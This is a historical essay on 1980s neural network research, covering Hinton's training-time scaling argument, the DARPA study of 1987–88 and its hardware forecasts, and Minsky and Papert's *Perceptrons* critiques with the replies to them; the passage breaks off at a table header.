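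Rumelhart also thought that the computers researchers use influence their theories. He recalled a class some fifteen years earlier in which a sceptical student asked whether his theories would be different if computers were parallel instead of serial, and he conceded that they might well be. Waltz had made much the same point about AI researchers and the methods they were willing to consider. In a 1987 paper, Waltz also made one of the boldest promises about size, writing that one advantage of connectionist models was that they could possibly be scaled up "by many orders of magnitude". However, he doubted that they could learn all of language from experience. His promise has held up better than his doubt, since the language models of the 2020s learned to write fluently from examples of text.

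### Hinton's obstacles

Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to develop back-propagation, described the obstacles more exactly than most supporters did. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton (1989) surveyed the learning methods of the day and concluded that they worked well on small tasks. Most of them were slow, however, and nobody had a good theory of when they would generalise correctly to new cases.

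He explained the slowness of back-propagation by multiplying three quantities, each of which grows with the number of weights, N:

- The time to process one example is proportional to N, since every weight takes part.
- The number of examples is also proportional to N, if there are to be enough of them to strain the network's capacity, which he put at about two bits per weight.
- The number of times the program must update the weights is roughly proportional to N as well.

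total training time ∝ N × N × N = N³

By Hinton's formula, a network with ten times as many weights needs a thousand times as much training. Training a network ten times the size of NETtalk would take a Sun 3 between 14 months and three years, instead of about a day. The Cray would take two to six days, but it would need between six and fifteen years for a network a hundred times the size of NETtalk.

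Hinton's formula was a reasonable summary in 1989, but the third quantity is its weakest part. He called it an empirical observation that depends on the task, and it matches the DARPA panel's rule of thumb that a network needs as many passes as it has examples. He cited one supporting case, in which the number of updates grew slightly faster than the number of examples. Tesauro had obtained that result in *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning* with a task that forces a network to memorise, which was to decide whether the number of 1s among 32 inputs is odd or even. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so learning one example does not help with its neighbours. English spelling is far more regular, and NETtalk needed only about a hundredth of the passes that the rule of thumb predicts. The language models of the 2020s usually go through most of their training text about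 once, whatever their size, which removes one N and leaves training time growing roughly as N².

Two engineers, Joshua Alspector and Robert Allen, were making a chip that would run one kind of network about a million times as fast as a simulation on a VAX. Hinton thought this would greatly help researchers to explore small networks but was "not a panacea", because how training time grew with network size mattered more than the speed of the chip. If training time grows as N³, a machine a million times as fast can train a network only a hundred times as large in the same time. If it grew as N × log N, the same machine could handle a network more than 400,000 times as large as NETtalk. Giving every connection its own processor would reduce N³ to N², but the amount of hardware would have to grow with the network.

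Using the slopes more cleverly could bring some improvement. Sutton, in *Two Problems with Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures for Networks* (1986), had argued that steepest descent is particularly bad when the error, pictured as a landscape over the weights, contains ravines. The slope then points mostly across the ravine, so large steps jump from side to side and small steps make slow progress along the floor. In Japan, Haffner, Waibel and colleagues (1988), in *音声ニューラルネットワークのためのバックプロパゲーションアルゴリズムの高速化* (roughly, "Speeding up back-propagation for speech networks"), updated the weights more often and took the largest steps that did not overshoot. On a parallel computer, their network learned to tell apart one speaker's "b", "d" and "g" in less than a minute. Learning all the Japanese consonants took an hour and 5,000 examples, and the network then identified 96.7%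 of new examples correctly. They had improved both the method and the machine, so we cannot tell from their result how much each contributed.

Hinton expected "much bigger improvements" from dividing a network into modules. Each module would learn a compact code for one part of the input, such as a patch of a picture, and the codes would become the input to the next level of modules. All the modules on one level could learn at the same time on parallel hardware, so training time would grow only with the number of levels. If each level halved the number of values, a million inputs would need 20 levels and two million would need 21. The improvements depended on the data having such a layered structure and on the designer knowing what it was.

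The modules would learn without a teacher. Normal back-propagation requires someone to supply the right answer for every example, but Hinton explained that the input could provide it. A network might have to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a small hidden layer, or use one part of a sequence to predict the next. He suggested using prediction for speech but did not yet know whether it would beat the standard technique. Companies later trained language models this way, by having them predict the next word of a text. But they generally trained the whole network together, so they did not save time as Hinton had planned to by training one module at a time.

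Networks also needed a lot of data. A network that looked at a picture of a sound would need "an immense amount of training data" just to learn that a "b" is the same sound when it comes a moment later. Hinton built that fact into the network by applying the same weights at every moment. Kevin Lang, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had used such a network to tell the spoken words "bee", "dee", "ee" and "vee" apart in heavy noise, and it compared well with the best existing method. Atlas and Suzuki described retraining from several random starts to avoid mediocre solutions, but Hinton was more hopeful on this point. He wrote that back-propagation rarely got stuck in a poor solution if the network had a few more units than it needed.

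He ended with cautious hopes. Better scaling "may be developed", speech recognition "may actually succeed", new technology might allow much larger networks, and the work might help to explain real brains. He did not claim that the brain learns by back-propagation, since he knew of no evidence that neurons can send error signals backwards.

### Companies, forecasts and dates

Business claims were bolder. In September 1988 the Los Angeles Times article *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning* reported that about 250 companies worldwide had significant neural-network projects and that the United States had 35 to 40 start-ups, two of which sold shares to the public. In Popular Science in February 1989, Naomi Freundlich counted more than 100 companies working on neural networks, including IBM, AT&T and Fujitsu. The magazine reprinted her article for its 150th anniversary in *A forecast on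 artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. Neither article explained what counted as working on neural networks, so the figures show only that interest was wide.

Tom Schwartz, an industry consultant, made the most specific forecast. He expected sales of the software and boards for building networks to grow by 50% a year and reach $150 million by 1992, which implies sales of about $30 million in 1988. He counted fewer than 12 modelling programs in use in June 1987 and almost 10,000 in July 1988, so he was extending a trend about a year old. There seems to be no published total for 1992 to compare with his forecast.

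In 1988 the Los Angeles Times found at least four uses of neural networks in operation. The most sophisticated was a system for judging mortgage applications from Nestor, a Rhode Island company. Nestor claimed that it was much more consistent than human underwriters, though consistency doesn't show that its judgments were correct. Nestor's founder, the Nobel-winning physicist Leon Cooper, thought the technology would be as important as the telephone or the transistor, but gave no date. The newspaper wrote that the scientists involved expected it to change computing dramatically within two decades. By 2008 neural networks were used to read cheques and look for card fraud, but most computing did without them, and the dramatic change came in the following decade.

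Bernard Widrow was more careful and more accurate, telling the paper that building a whole brain might take a thousand years but that some useful applications would come in the next decade. In 1998 AT&T researchers reported that their neural-network cheque reader was handling several million cheques a day. Gerald Michalski, a market analyst, said in 1988 that neural networks were "not an industry yet".

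Robert Hecht-Nielsen's San Diego company, Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer, sold boards, including the ANZA, that ran simulated networks inside a personal computer. It later succeeded with software, and its best-known product in the 1990s was a program that used a neural network to spot fraudulent card payments.

Press reports could also make networks sound better than ordinary computers at tasks where they were not. Freundlich credited the physicist John Hopfield with a network that could solve the "travelling salesman" problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. She added that ordinary computers had long failed at it. Hopfield's published tests went up to 30 cities, and the network did not always find the shortest route. In 1987 two mathematicians used a conventional computer to find the shortest route through 532 cities.

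### Was hardware behind the revival?

Several supporters credited the return of neural networks partly to hardware. Freundlich attributed it to cheap memory, greater computer power and better learning rules, of which she thought back-propagation the most important. Hinton wrote that advances in chip design had made massively parallel machines easier to build, which had contributed to the new interest. Roth credited new learning algorithms and special-purpose hardware in *Neural-Network Technology and Its Applications* (1988), a survey from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. He described neural networks as drawing on parallel machines that "can only now be realized".

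Schwartz's comments to Freundlich count against Roth's explanation. Schwartz estimated that 99% of what people called neural nets were software simulations running on conventional processors. If so, parallel hardware may have raised hopes, but few networks ran on it. Schwartz thought that the networks of the 1960s had stalled because nobody had a good rule for training several layers. Ordinary computers are a better explanation, although by Moravec's account a typical AI researcher's machine was hardly faster in the mid-1980s than in the mid-1960s. But computers had become cheaper, so many more people could leave a network training overnight, and after 1986 they had a training method worth using.

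Some of the necessary hardware was also still missing. In February 1988 the trade paper Computerworld published an article on the "glamour and glitches" of neural networks, which the McGovern Foundation summarised decades later in *Neural networks generate interest and innovation in artificial intelligence*. Researchers told Computerworld that some problems involved so much data that engineers would have to develop special hardware for them. They also warned that a network might "pick out bogus variables" and, unlike a rule-based program, could not explain its decisions.

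Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon advised simulating networks on ordinary digital machines before building chips for them. He told Freundlich that a chip for a single network could take two or three years to build, and Hecht-Nielsen counted at least fifty types of network under study.

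## What did the DARPA study of 1987–88 conclude?

In the summer of 1987, DARPA had to decide whether to return to neural networks, which it had largely dropped around twenty years earlier. Jasper Lupo of its Tactical Technology Office gathered a few advisers, who suggested asking researchers for papers on what the agency might fund. Almost 300 papers arrived. One of the advisers, Alfred Gschwendtner of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had already proposed a national study, and DARPA assigned it to his laboratory. The study ran from 8 October 1987 to 26 February 1988. The laboratory's report, published the following year, is the fullest assessment of neural networks from the 1980s.

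Lupo wrote in June 1988 that neural networks would provide "the next major advance in computing technology", after fast arithmetic and symbolic AI. The laboratory was less enthusiastic in its own summary, where it forecast that neural networks would find a niche beside expert systems and databases and called it highly unlikely that they would replace either.

### The panels and Feynman's questions

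Bernard Widrow of Stanford directed the study. Five panels covered the state of intelligent systems, theory, simulation tools, applications and future hardware, and a sixth drew up a plan for DARPA. Panel members interviewed hundreds of researchers and heard about 250 presentations, almost all on work in the United States because time was short.

Most of the study's members already worked on neural networks, and some worked for companies that sold neural network products. Andrew Penz of Texas Instruments, which made the Odyssey board, chaired the panel on simulation tools. Its members included two people from Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer, which made the ANZA, one from TRW, which made the Mark III, and one from SAIC, which made the Delta. Charles Elbaum of Nestor sat on the applications panel, and Nestor's founder, Leon Cooper, advised Widrow. These people knew the products well, but they stood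 to gain if DARPA concluded that the field needed more of them.

The panels also heard from outsiders. Marvin Minsky had no seat on a panel, but on 20 October 1987 he spoke at a workshop on AI under the title "Progress in Neural Networks?". The physicist Richard Feynman, who died in February 1988, asked three questions that members repeated throughout the study:

- What good are neural networks?
- How do you know that?
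- What other techniques can achieve the same objectives, and how well do they work?

Widrow thought that exaggerated claims were damaging the field's reputation, and blamed them on the habit of talking about modelling the brain. He set a similar standard, writing that researchers would have to show that networks could solve difficult and important problems "in a unique and superior way".

### Seventy-seven applications, four in use

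Researchers described 77 applications to the study. The largest group, 31, dealt with vision, and only six dealt with speech. Lincoln Laboratory judged many of them redundant and others uninteresting, and chose eleven typical ones for closer review. Four of the eleven had reached users:

| Application | Developer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Nestor | Judged loan applications, learning from past loans that people had repaid or defaulted on |
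| Process monitor | GTE | Watched sensors on a fluorescent-lamp production line and stopped the line when something went wrong |
| Word recogniser | Intel | Recognised a vocabulary of 100 words |
| Adaptive channel equaliser | Not named | Stabilised voice signals on virtually all long-distance telephone systems |

These four are weak evidence about what networks with hidden layers could do. The process monitor, which GTE was still installing, had a single layer. The equaliser, by far the most widely used, had a single unit. It belongs to a line of telephone devices that grew out of a learning rule Widrow and Ted Hoff devised around 1960, and Hoff sat on three of the study's panels. The equaliser showed that adjustable weights could be useful, but it gave no evidence about large networks. The laboratory also wrote that all four ran on personal computers, which is hard to believe of the equaliser,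 a device in the telephone network.

The experimental systems are better evidence on Feynman's question about other techniques. Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory had trained a network to tell ten English vowels apart from two measurements of the sound's frequencies. He used half of about 330 recordings from 67 men, women and children for training and the other half for testing. After 50,000 training trials, the network made as many errors as the best conventional method. The network that told a metal cylinder from a rock by its sonar echo classified 90% of 104 new echoes correctly. The laboratory said this compared favourably with both human operators and conventional classifiers.

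Nestor's program for reading handwritten Japanese characters recognised about 2,500 of them with better than 92% accuracy. Lincoln Laboratory compared it with the average Japanese reader, who knows between 1,800 and 3,000 characters. But this compares only vocabulary size, and a person who misread one character in thirteen would have difficulty reading a newspaper.

A robot at Martin Marietta came closest to Widrow's standard. It had to slide a forklift into pallets lying at odd angles on a conveyor, using infrared sensors on the fork. Engineers found this hard to program because the right movement depends on the sensor readings in a complicated way. Instead, a person guided the fork into the pallet by hand while the network adjusted its weights to copy the movement. After as few as seven demonstrations, the robot could reach the pallet from any starting point.

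### Comparing computers with flies and people

To judge the machines, the study drew a chart with the number of interconnects a system could store along the bottom and the number it could process per second up the side. Animals, computers and applications could all go on it. The figures for a person were a short calculation about the cerebral cortex:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each = 10¹⁴ interconnects

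10¹⁴ interconnects × 100 times a second = 10¹⁶ interconnects per second

These numbers are rough. The theory panel, in the same volume, estimated that the brain has 10 billion to 1,000 billion neurons with 1,000 to 100,000 connections each, so the number of interconnects could be ten times smaller than 10¹⁴ or a thousand times larger. The uncertainty hardly affected the argument, because a person was far off the chart in any case.

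The study estimated that a fly performs about 10⁹ interconnects per second, and the estimate has held up well. In 2024 an international team published a complete map of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. At 100 operations a second each, those connections would perform 5 × 10⁹ operations per second. The simulators of 1988 reached roughly 10⁷ interconnects per second, so a typical machine was a hundred times slower than a fly and a billion times slower than a person. Lincoln Laboratory concluded that existing tools fell "far short" of even modest animals.

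This comparison shows how much more arithmetic researchers would have needed to copy a fly, but it doesn't show that a lack of arithmetic stopped them. Nobody in 1988 knew how a fly's neurons were connected or how strong the connections were, so a researcher with a machine a hundred times faster would still not have known what to run on it. McCarthy had made the same objection to Moravec in 1976.

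### Was hardware holding the field back?

The study's conclusions about hardware seem to contradict each other. Lincoln Laboratory plotted the applications on the chart, where they filled only a small patch in the lower left corner, well within the capacity of existing simulators, and concluded that available machines met current needs. Yet the study's general conclusions end with a warning that hardware was limiting important applications, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

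According to Lincoln Laboratory, developers had no funding, so they built what would run on cheap personal computers. The machine speeds support this, since the Cray X-MP was two thousand times as fast as the IBM PC/AT. A developer could approach the PC's limits while using only a small fraction of the Cray's speed.

A personal computer could comfortably train the sonar network. With 12 hidden units, the network had 744 connections, and it trained for about 30,000 trials. If learning takes two to five times as much work as running, this would have taken 30 to 75 minutes on a PC/AT. NETtalk had 25 times as many connections and far more training examples, and would have taken four to eleven days on the same machine. Anyone who wanted to try ten versions of NETtalk needed a better computer. Most developers in the survey had the typical researcher's computer rather than the best one, to use the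 distinction in Hanson's question to Moravec.

One application did reach the limits of the hardware. To complete the shape of a tank partly hidden by trees in a laser-radar image, it used a network based on Stephen Grossberg's model of how people see outlines. The network had 400,000 units and 17 million interconnects, and ran slowly on a VAX. At the 100,000 interconnects per second that the study gave for that machine, a single pass would take nearly three minutes. Processing ten images a second, with one pass each, would take 170 million interconnects per second, more than the study projected even for the MX-1/16, the fastest machine on its list. The claim that hardware was the obstacle is therefore convincing for vision, where the military had the strongest interest, but there is little sign that it was true for reading loan applications or sorting vowels.

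The laboratory's concerns about hardware also went beyond speed. It complained that massively parallel computers were very hard to program and that researchers could not join several together to make a bigger one. They needed machines on which they could quickly test many ideas against many data sets. Some of these problems called for better software.

The warning of a second wilderness for lack of machines doesn't fit the study's own history of the field, which attributed the first to Minsky and Papert's criticism and DARPA's change of course. The study credited cheaper computers with helping the revival, but it did not say that slow ones had caused the decline. The warning reads more like an argument for funding, from people who had lived through a period without it.

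### The forecast of 10¹² interconnects per second

The study also expected new technology to reach 10¹⁰ interconnects of storage and 10¹² interconnects per second within five or six years. It predicted that neural network research would face no major hardware bottlenecks over that period if somebody funded a balanced programme to develop both speed and storage. This condition mostly reconciles the prediction with the warning about the wilderness, since both imply that hardware would be adequate if DARPA funded it.

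The forecast itself was very optimistic. Going from 10⁷ to 10¹² is a hundred-thousandfold increase. Even at the pace that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme aimed for, the increase would take nearly seventeen years. The study expected to do better by combining several kinds of progress:

- **Signal-processing chips.** Machines such as the MX-1/16 already combined 16 of them, and the study expected useful simulators of this kind within a few years.
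- **Faster materials and devices.** Chips made of gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that can switch faster than silicon, might together reach 10¹⁰ interconnects per second within five years. Charge-coupled devices, which compute by moving packets of electric charge, might be ready in about three.
- **Analog chips.** These would store each weight as a resistor, so they would need no separate memory. Stacking a thousand or more could bring their storage to between 10⁸ and 10⁹ interconnects.
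- **Optical devices.** These would store the weights as holograms in a crystal and read them with light.

On the laboratory's timeline, only optical devices reached 10¹² interconnects per second or 10¹⁰ interconnects of storage. The laboratory also described optics as the least mature technology and optical storage as "a little uncertain". Northrop was developing an optical network that it hoped would exceed 10⁸ interconnects of storage and 10⁹ interconnects per second. Even at those figures, the network would have been a hundred times too small and a thousand times too slow.

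Another weakness is that several of these speeds were for chips that could run a network but not train one. Carver Mead's silicon retina at Caltech had 48 by 48 light sensors and circuits that brought out changes in contrast, much as the eye does. The study's projected speed for a version with 128 by 128 sensors was 10⁸ interconnects per second. But the chip's connections were fixed, so that speed would not have shortened training.

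Training could have been a bottleneck even if the forecast had come true. In a month, the forecast machine, running at 10¹² interconnects per second, could have trained a network of about 9 to 12 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the 10 billion it could store. This estimate scales up from NETtalk using Hinton's rule that training work grows with the cube of the number of weights. If the work grew only with the square, the limit would be 200 to 300 million weights, still well short of 10 billion. The study's chart covered only storage and speed, so it did not show the limit on training.

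In Popular Science, Freundlich reported DARPA's projection that artificial networks could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system in five years, enough to detect stealth aircraft or watch over a battlefield. Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, told her that bees were "pretty smart compared with smart weapons", since they can evade and can choose routes and targets.

### What the theory panel thought was missing

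The panel on theory, whose members included Jerome Feldman and Richard Sutton, put much less emphasis on hardware. It called for basic research in preference to large demonstrations, and warned against expecting important new applications until more of that research was done. Only one of its twelve recommendations was about computing power. The panel asked for computers close to the researchers who would use them, because learning from large databases took so much calculation.

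The panel knew that, with enough units, a network with two hidden layers of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, which mathematicians had recently proved. But the proof did not show how many units a particular problem would need, or that training would find the right weights. The panel reported that back-propagation often needed many passes through the data on complicated problems, which set "a practical limit to the size of networks" that people could train.

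The panel borrowed a definition of learnability from a new branch of computer science. A type of problem counts as learnable if the number of examples needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. It does not count if the growth is exponential, meaning that each extra input multiplies the number of examples. The panel compared two cases for a single unit with d yes-or-no inputs, trained with the perceptron's learning rule. In the worst case, learning an arbitrary rule that the unit can represent takes more than 2ᵈ trials. Learning a simple "or" rule, which answers yes when at least one of certain inputs is on, takes fewer than d² trials.

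| Inputs | Trials for an arbitrary rule (more than) | Trials for an "or" rule (fewer than) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 400 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 900 |

A machine a thousand times faster would learn the arbitrary rule with 30 inputs only as quickly as the slower machine had learned it with 20. Changing the problem into an "or" would save far more time.

The panel saw a practical way to train a network in two stages. A lower layer first sorts the examples into clusters of similar ones, without being given the right answers, so that each hidden unit stands for one cluster. The output unit then only has to learn which clusters belong to its class, and it answers yes if the hidden unit for any of them is active. On one classification problem, networks of this kind typically learned in fewer than 500 trials, while back-propagation took more than 60,000. The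 change of method cut the number of trials more than a hundredfold, a gain not far below the difference in speed between a Sun 3 and a Cray.

The panel noted that a better way of representing the data often cut training time by orders of magnitude but required a larger network. The clustering method works only if examples that lie close together usually belong to the same class. For Tesauro's odd-or-even task, the lower layer would need a separate cluster for nearly every example.

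The panel also listed many open questions. There was no theory of how large a network should be for a given amount of training data, which matters because a network with too many weights can memorise its examples without learning anything general. Researchers had proved that training could become impractically slow when a network had to learn arbitrary rules, but had few results for the more regular problems that people cared about. The panel called learning to recognise patterns that unfold over time, such as speech, a major unsolved problem.

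The panel was also concerned about the lack of shared data. Speech researchers had some common collections of recordings for comparing methods, but the panel found no such databases in vision and wanted standard tasks in robotics too. Without them, each group tested its network on its own examples, which made it difficult to answer Feynman's question about how well other techniques worked.

The theory panel's doubts appear in one important passage of the general summary. Lincoln Laboratory described a program for finding a cat in a backyard. With conventional methods, people would analyse the pictures, invent a procedure and write the program, then start again to find a mouse. A neural network could learn from new examples instead. But the laboratory declined to conclude that networks would save time and effort, because too little was known about how long training would take on large, realistic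 problems, and designing a network might prove as laborious as designing a program. This judgement was more careful than the warning about the wilderness. It left open whether networks would save effort, and the value of faster hardware depended on the answer.

### The recommended budget and the first grant

In September 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported a recommendation that DARPA spend $400 million on neural networks over the next eight years, which would be one of the largest research programmes in its history. Edward Rosenfeld, who edited a newsletter on the field, expected the armed services to add a similar amount. Freundlich also gave the figure of $400 million and attributed the recommendation to the study. *Military Funding*, an undated web page at Swarthmore College that relies on an essay by Tyler Folsom, puts the proposal at $390 million. It adds that DARPA had identified seven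 defence uses, all of them complex sonar, radar or infrared systems.

DARPA committed much less than that. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that researchers could expect a two-year programme of "seed grants". In November 1988, the Pentagon announced that DARPA would spend $33 million over 17 months to determine the potential advantages of neural networks and develop the necessary hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times' news column *The Nation* (1988). Officials would review the results before deciding whether to spend more.

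DARPA announced $33 million over 17 months, about 8% of the recommended $400 million over eight years. That was about $23 million a year, a little under half the recommended average of $50 million. Research programmes often begin slowly, so the first grant alone does not show that the agency had rejected the larger plan.

These news reports give no reason for the smaller commitment. DARPA may have taken the theory panel's advice and wanted basic questions settled before it paid for large demonstrations. The programme's purpose supports this explanation, since testing the advantages of networks over conventional computers is close to what Feynman had asked the study to do. But the grant also included money for hardware, and an agency that was short of funds or doubted the field might have done the same.

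## Why did Minsky and Papert doubt that neural networks would work on large problems?

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert argued that on some tasks the size of a network, the size of its weights and the time it needs to learn can all grow far faster than the task does. If so, a network that did well on a small problem might be useless on a larger version of it, even on a much better computer. Their theorems covered one simple kind of network, but in a new prologue and epilogue to the 1988 reissue, they argued that networks trained by back-propagation still had this problem.

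### The machine in the 1969 book

People often summarise the book as a proof that a single unit can't compute exclusive or. That fact takes only a few lines to prove, and the book analyses a more capable machine. It looks at a figure made of black points on a grid, which the book calls the retina. A set of detectors each examines some of the points and answers 1 or 0, and then a single unit takes a weighted vote:

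answer = 1 if a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ > θ, otherwise 0

Here φ₁ to φₙ are the detectors' outputs, a₁ to aₙ are the weights, and θ is the threshold. Learning changes only the weights and the threshold. The designer fixes the detectors beforehand, and Rosenblatt's group usually chose them at random.

Minsky and Papert restricted the detectors because a single unrestricted detector could do the whole task, and the vote would merely pass on its answer. They limited each detector either to a patch of limited width or to a limited number of points anywhere on the grid. They defined a task's order as the smallest number of points per detector that suffices for it.

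Convexity, for example, has order 3. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a black figure on a white grid is convex unless a white point lies on the line between two black ones. Detectors that each check three points can find every such white point, however large the grid is.

### Connectedness

No machine whose detectors see only small patches of a figure can tell whether the figure is all in one piece, though the question does not look especially hard. The proof uses four figures. Each has three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The bars are so long that no detector sees both ends.

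| Left link goes to | Right link goes to | Is the figure in one piece? | Example of a score (above 0 means "one piece") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | No, the bottom bar is loose | −1 |
| Bottom | Top | Yes | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Top | Bottom | Yes | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Bottom | Bottom | No, the top bar is loose | −1 + 2 + 3 = 4 |

To get the second and third figures right, the machine must raise its score when either link moves from top to bottom. When both links move, the detectors at each end get the same input as when only the link at that end moved, so the two increases add up. The last figure must therefore score higher still, and the machine wrongly classifies it as one piece. Any weights that get the first three figures right lead to the same error. The figure is in one piece exactly when the links go to different bars, so the machine has to compute the exclusive or of two facts that no single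 detector can pick up together.

The book extends the result to detectors that can look at points anywhere on the grid. Deciding whether a figure on a 100 × 100 grid is connected requires some detectors that each look at many hundreds of points. There are so many possible detectors of that size that a random selection of reasonable size is very unlikely to include the right ones.

### Parity

Parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd, is the extreme case. Its order is n, the number of points on the grid, so it requires at least one single detector that looks at the whole grid.

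The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on how many points are black. The weights can therefore be averaged over every rearrangement of the points without changing the answers, and the averaged score depends only on the number of black points, t. If no detector looks at more than k points, that score is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. The score must be above the threshold when t is odd and not above it when t is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as t goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross the threshold at most k times, so k must be at least n.

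The weights grow too. With three points, and detectors that answer 1 when all their points are black, the solution is:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

One black point scores 1, two score 2 − 2 = 0, and three score 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. Each point added to the grid doubles the largest weight. A grid of 20 points needs more than a million detectors of this kind and a largest weight of 524,288. No other choice of weights avoids this growth while keeping odd and even scores at least 1 apart.

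Minsky and Papert concluded that no simple analog device could store the whole range of weights needed for some tasks on more than about 20 points. The analog chips that the DARPA study hoped for could not have performed those tasks.

They also gave cases in which learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the grid. Supporters of the perceptron often cited a theorem that its learning rule will eventually find the right weights if they exist. Minsky and Papert dismissed this as empty, because a machine with a finite number of settings could find them by trying every one. They thought the learning rule should be judged by how much faster it was than exhaustive search.

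### What the book guessed about deeper networks

These theorems do not cover networks that train their hidden units. If each hidden unit is an ordinary unit connected to every input, a network can compute the parity of n inputs with only n hidden units. The first turns on when at least one input is black, the second when at least two are, and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. With three black inputs it gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. This agrees with the theorem, since every hidden unit is connected to every input, but 20 inputs need only 420 connections instead of a million detectors.

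In the last chapter of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert addressed whether multilayer networks could learn. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to many layers was "sterile", but they considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment.

The experimental evidence in the introduction was weak. Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had tried perceptrons or similar machines, with generally disappointing results. They said the machines did well on very simple problems but got worse very rapidly on harder ones, and that making them larger or running them longer seldom helped much, but the passage gives no measurements. The machines were also small, and most trained only the final vote, so their failures provide little evidence about networks that learn their own detectors.

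Minsky and Papert did not oppose machines that learn, but they wrote that learning at a useful rate requires "significant prior structure". They cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program, whose features suited the game, as a good example. Hinton's speech network, twenty years later, had built-in structure of this kind.

The book contains an example of expert intuition being wrong. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert complain that every computer scientist "knows" that the number of multiplications needed to solve n linear equations grows as n³, though nobody could prove that fewer would not be enough. In the same year, the mathematician Volker Strassen proved that fewer are enough. Their judgment that deeper networks were sterile was also an unproven expert intuition.

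### The 1988 edition and Papert's essay

In the 1988 prologue to *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that they had considered updating the book but found that "little of significance had changed since 1969". In the epilogue they treated back-propagation as an efficient way to calculate slopes. Like any method that only moves downhill, it can therefore stop where every small step increases the error, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. They also argued that the brain owes its powers to many small specialised networks, connected in particular ways, rather than to one uniform network.

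Papert (1988) made the case more briefly in *One AI or Many?*, published in *Daedalus*. He admitted that he was not neutral, that some hostility lay behind the 1969 research, and that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer machines were central to the field. But he denied that the book was meant to end research on neural networks, and pointed out that more than half of it describes things perceptrons can do.

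Papert's main example, which he nicknamed Exor, was a network from *Parallel Distributed Processing* that had learned exclusive or. It needed 2,232 training cycles, or 558 passes through the four possible inputs. Each cycle gave it one input and feedback on whether its answer was right. Papert asked whether people should be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned "so slowly and laboriously". He thought a better question was which tasks such a network would learn faster, which more slowly, and why.

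He attributed part of the slowness to making one network do two things. To compute exor, the network had to learn to output yes for both one-zero and zero-one, and either is much easier to learn alone. The 1969 book contains a far worse case. Divide the grid into three equal regions, A, B and C. A vote in which each detector looks at a single point can decide whether A has more black points than C, and another can decide whether B has more than C. To decide whether both are true, a one-layer machine needs detectors that look at more and more points as the grid grows. A trained hidden layer avoids this particular problem, because two hidden units can each compute one of the votes and the output unit can check that both results are yes.

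The epilogue examined another network from *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which learned to tell whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical. It had only two hidden units and took more than a thousand passes through the 64 possible patterns. The weights from the inputs to each hidden unit were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 on one side of the middle, with equal and opposite weights in the mirrored positions on the other side. The weighted inputs therefore add up to zero only when the row is symmetrical. If the pattern continued, a row of 100 inputs would need a largest weight about 560 trillion times the smallest.

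That growth comes from having so few hidden units. If the network has two hidden units for each pair of inputs, one for each way the pair can differ, small weights are enough. A row of 100 inputs then needs only 100 hidden units. A larger network makes this problem much easier, which one would not expect from the 1969 remark about size.

Papert also denied that better computers had revived the field. He wrote that the influential demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease" and that supercomputers mattered mainly because they made the idea of a parallel mind exciting to the public. The first claim was certainly true of Exor. A network with two hidden units has nine weights, counting thresholds, so training it requires processing at most 100,000 interconnects, or four seconds on an IBM PC/AT.

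NETtalk is a harder test of the claim. The smaller NETtalk experiment would have taken one to three days on a PDP-10, which was about as fast as a VAX. A laboratory could have run it in 1970, but not easily on a shared machine.

### The reply from the PDP group

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had already responded to the 1969 book in 1986, in the chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* that presented back-propagation. They conceded that they could not guarantee a solution to every solvable problem, but wrote that in practice the method found one "in virtually every case". They concluded that the 1969 book's pessimism about multilayer machines was misplaced. They also reported an experiment by Yves Chauvin in which networks with 32 hidden units learned exclusive or in about half as many presentations as networks with two.

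This was a good answer to the worry that back-propagation would get stuck, and later practice has supported it. It was a weaker answer to the worry about growth, because the chapter's test problems were all small. Parity with four inputs, for example, took 2,825 passes through the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 presentations, which is twenty times as many presentations as Exor took with two inputs.

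Minsky later suspected that the published record was too favourable. In an undated comment posted online under his name, he wrote that people who work on neural networks don't announce the patterns their networks fail to learn, perhaps because they fear losing investors. He gave no examples, but researchers in most fields publish their successes more readily than their failures, so his complaint is a fair reason not to rely on a few demonstrations.

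### Would faster computers have answered them?

In 1988 Gerald Tesauro, who had already studied how training time depends on the number of examples, measured the growth on parity with Bob Janssens. They trained networks with between two and eight inputs and searched for the best settings, such as the step size, at each size. Training time grew roughly as 4ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs:

going from 2 inputs to 8: 4⁸ ÷ 4² = 4⁶ = 4,096 times as long

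The number of possible patterns doubles with each extra input, which explains a factor of two. The rest came from needing about twice as many passes through the patterns. This is a poor result by the book's standard, since a program that stored the right answer to each pattern in a table would need to see each one only once.

If training time grows as 4ⁿ, a machine that is s times as fast can handle only log₄(s) more inputs in the same time. The table ignores the growth of the network itself, so it slightly overstates how many inputs the faster machines can handle.

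| Change of machine | Increase in speed | Extra parity inputs |
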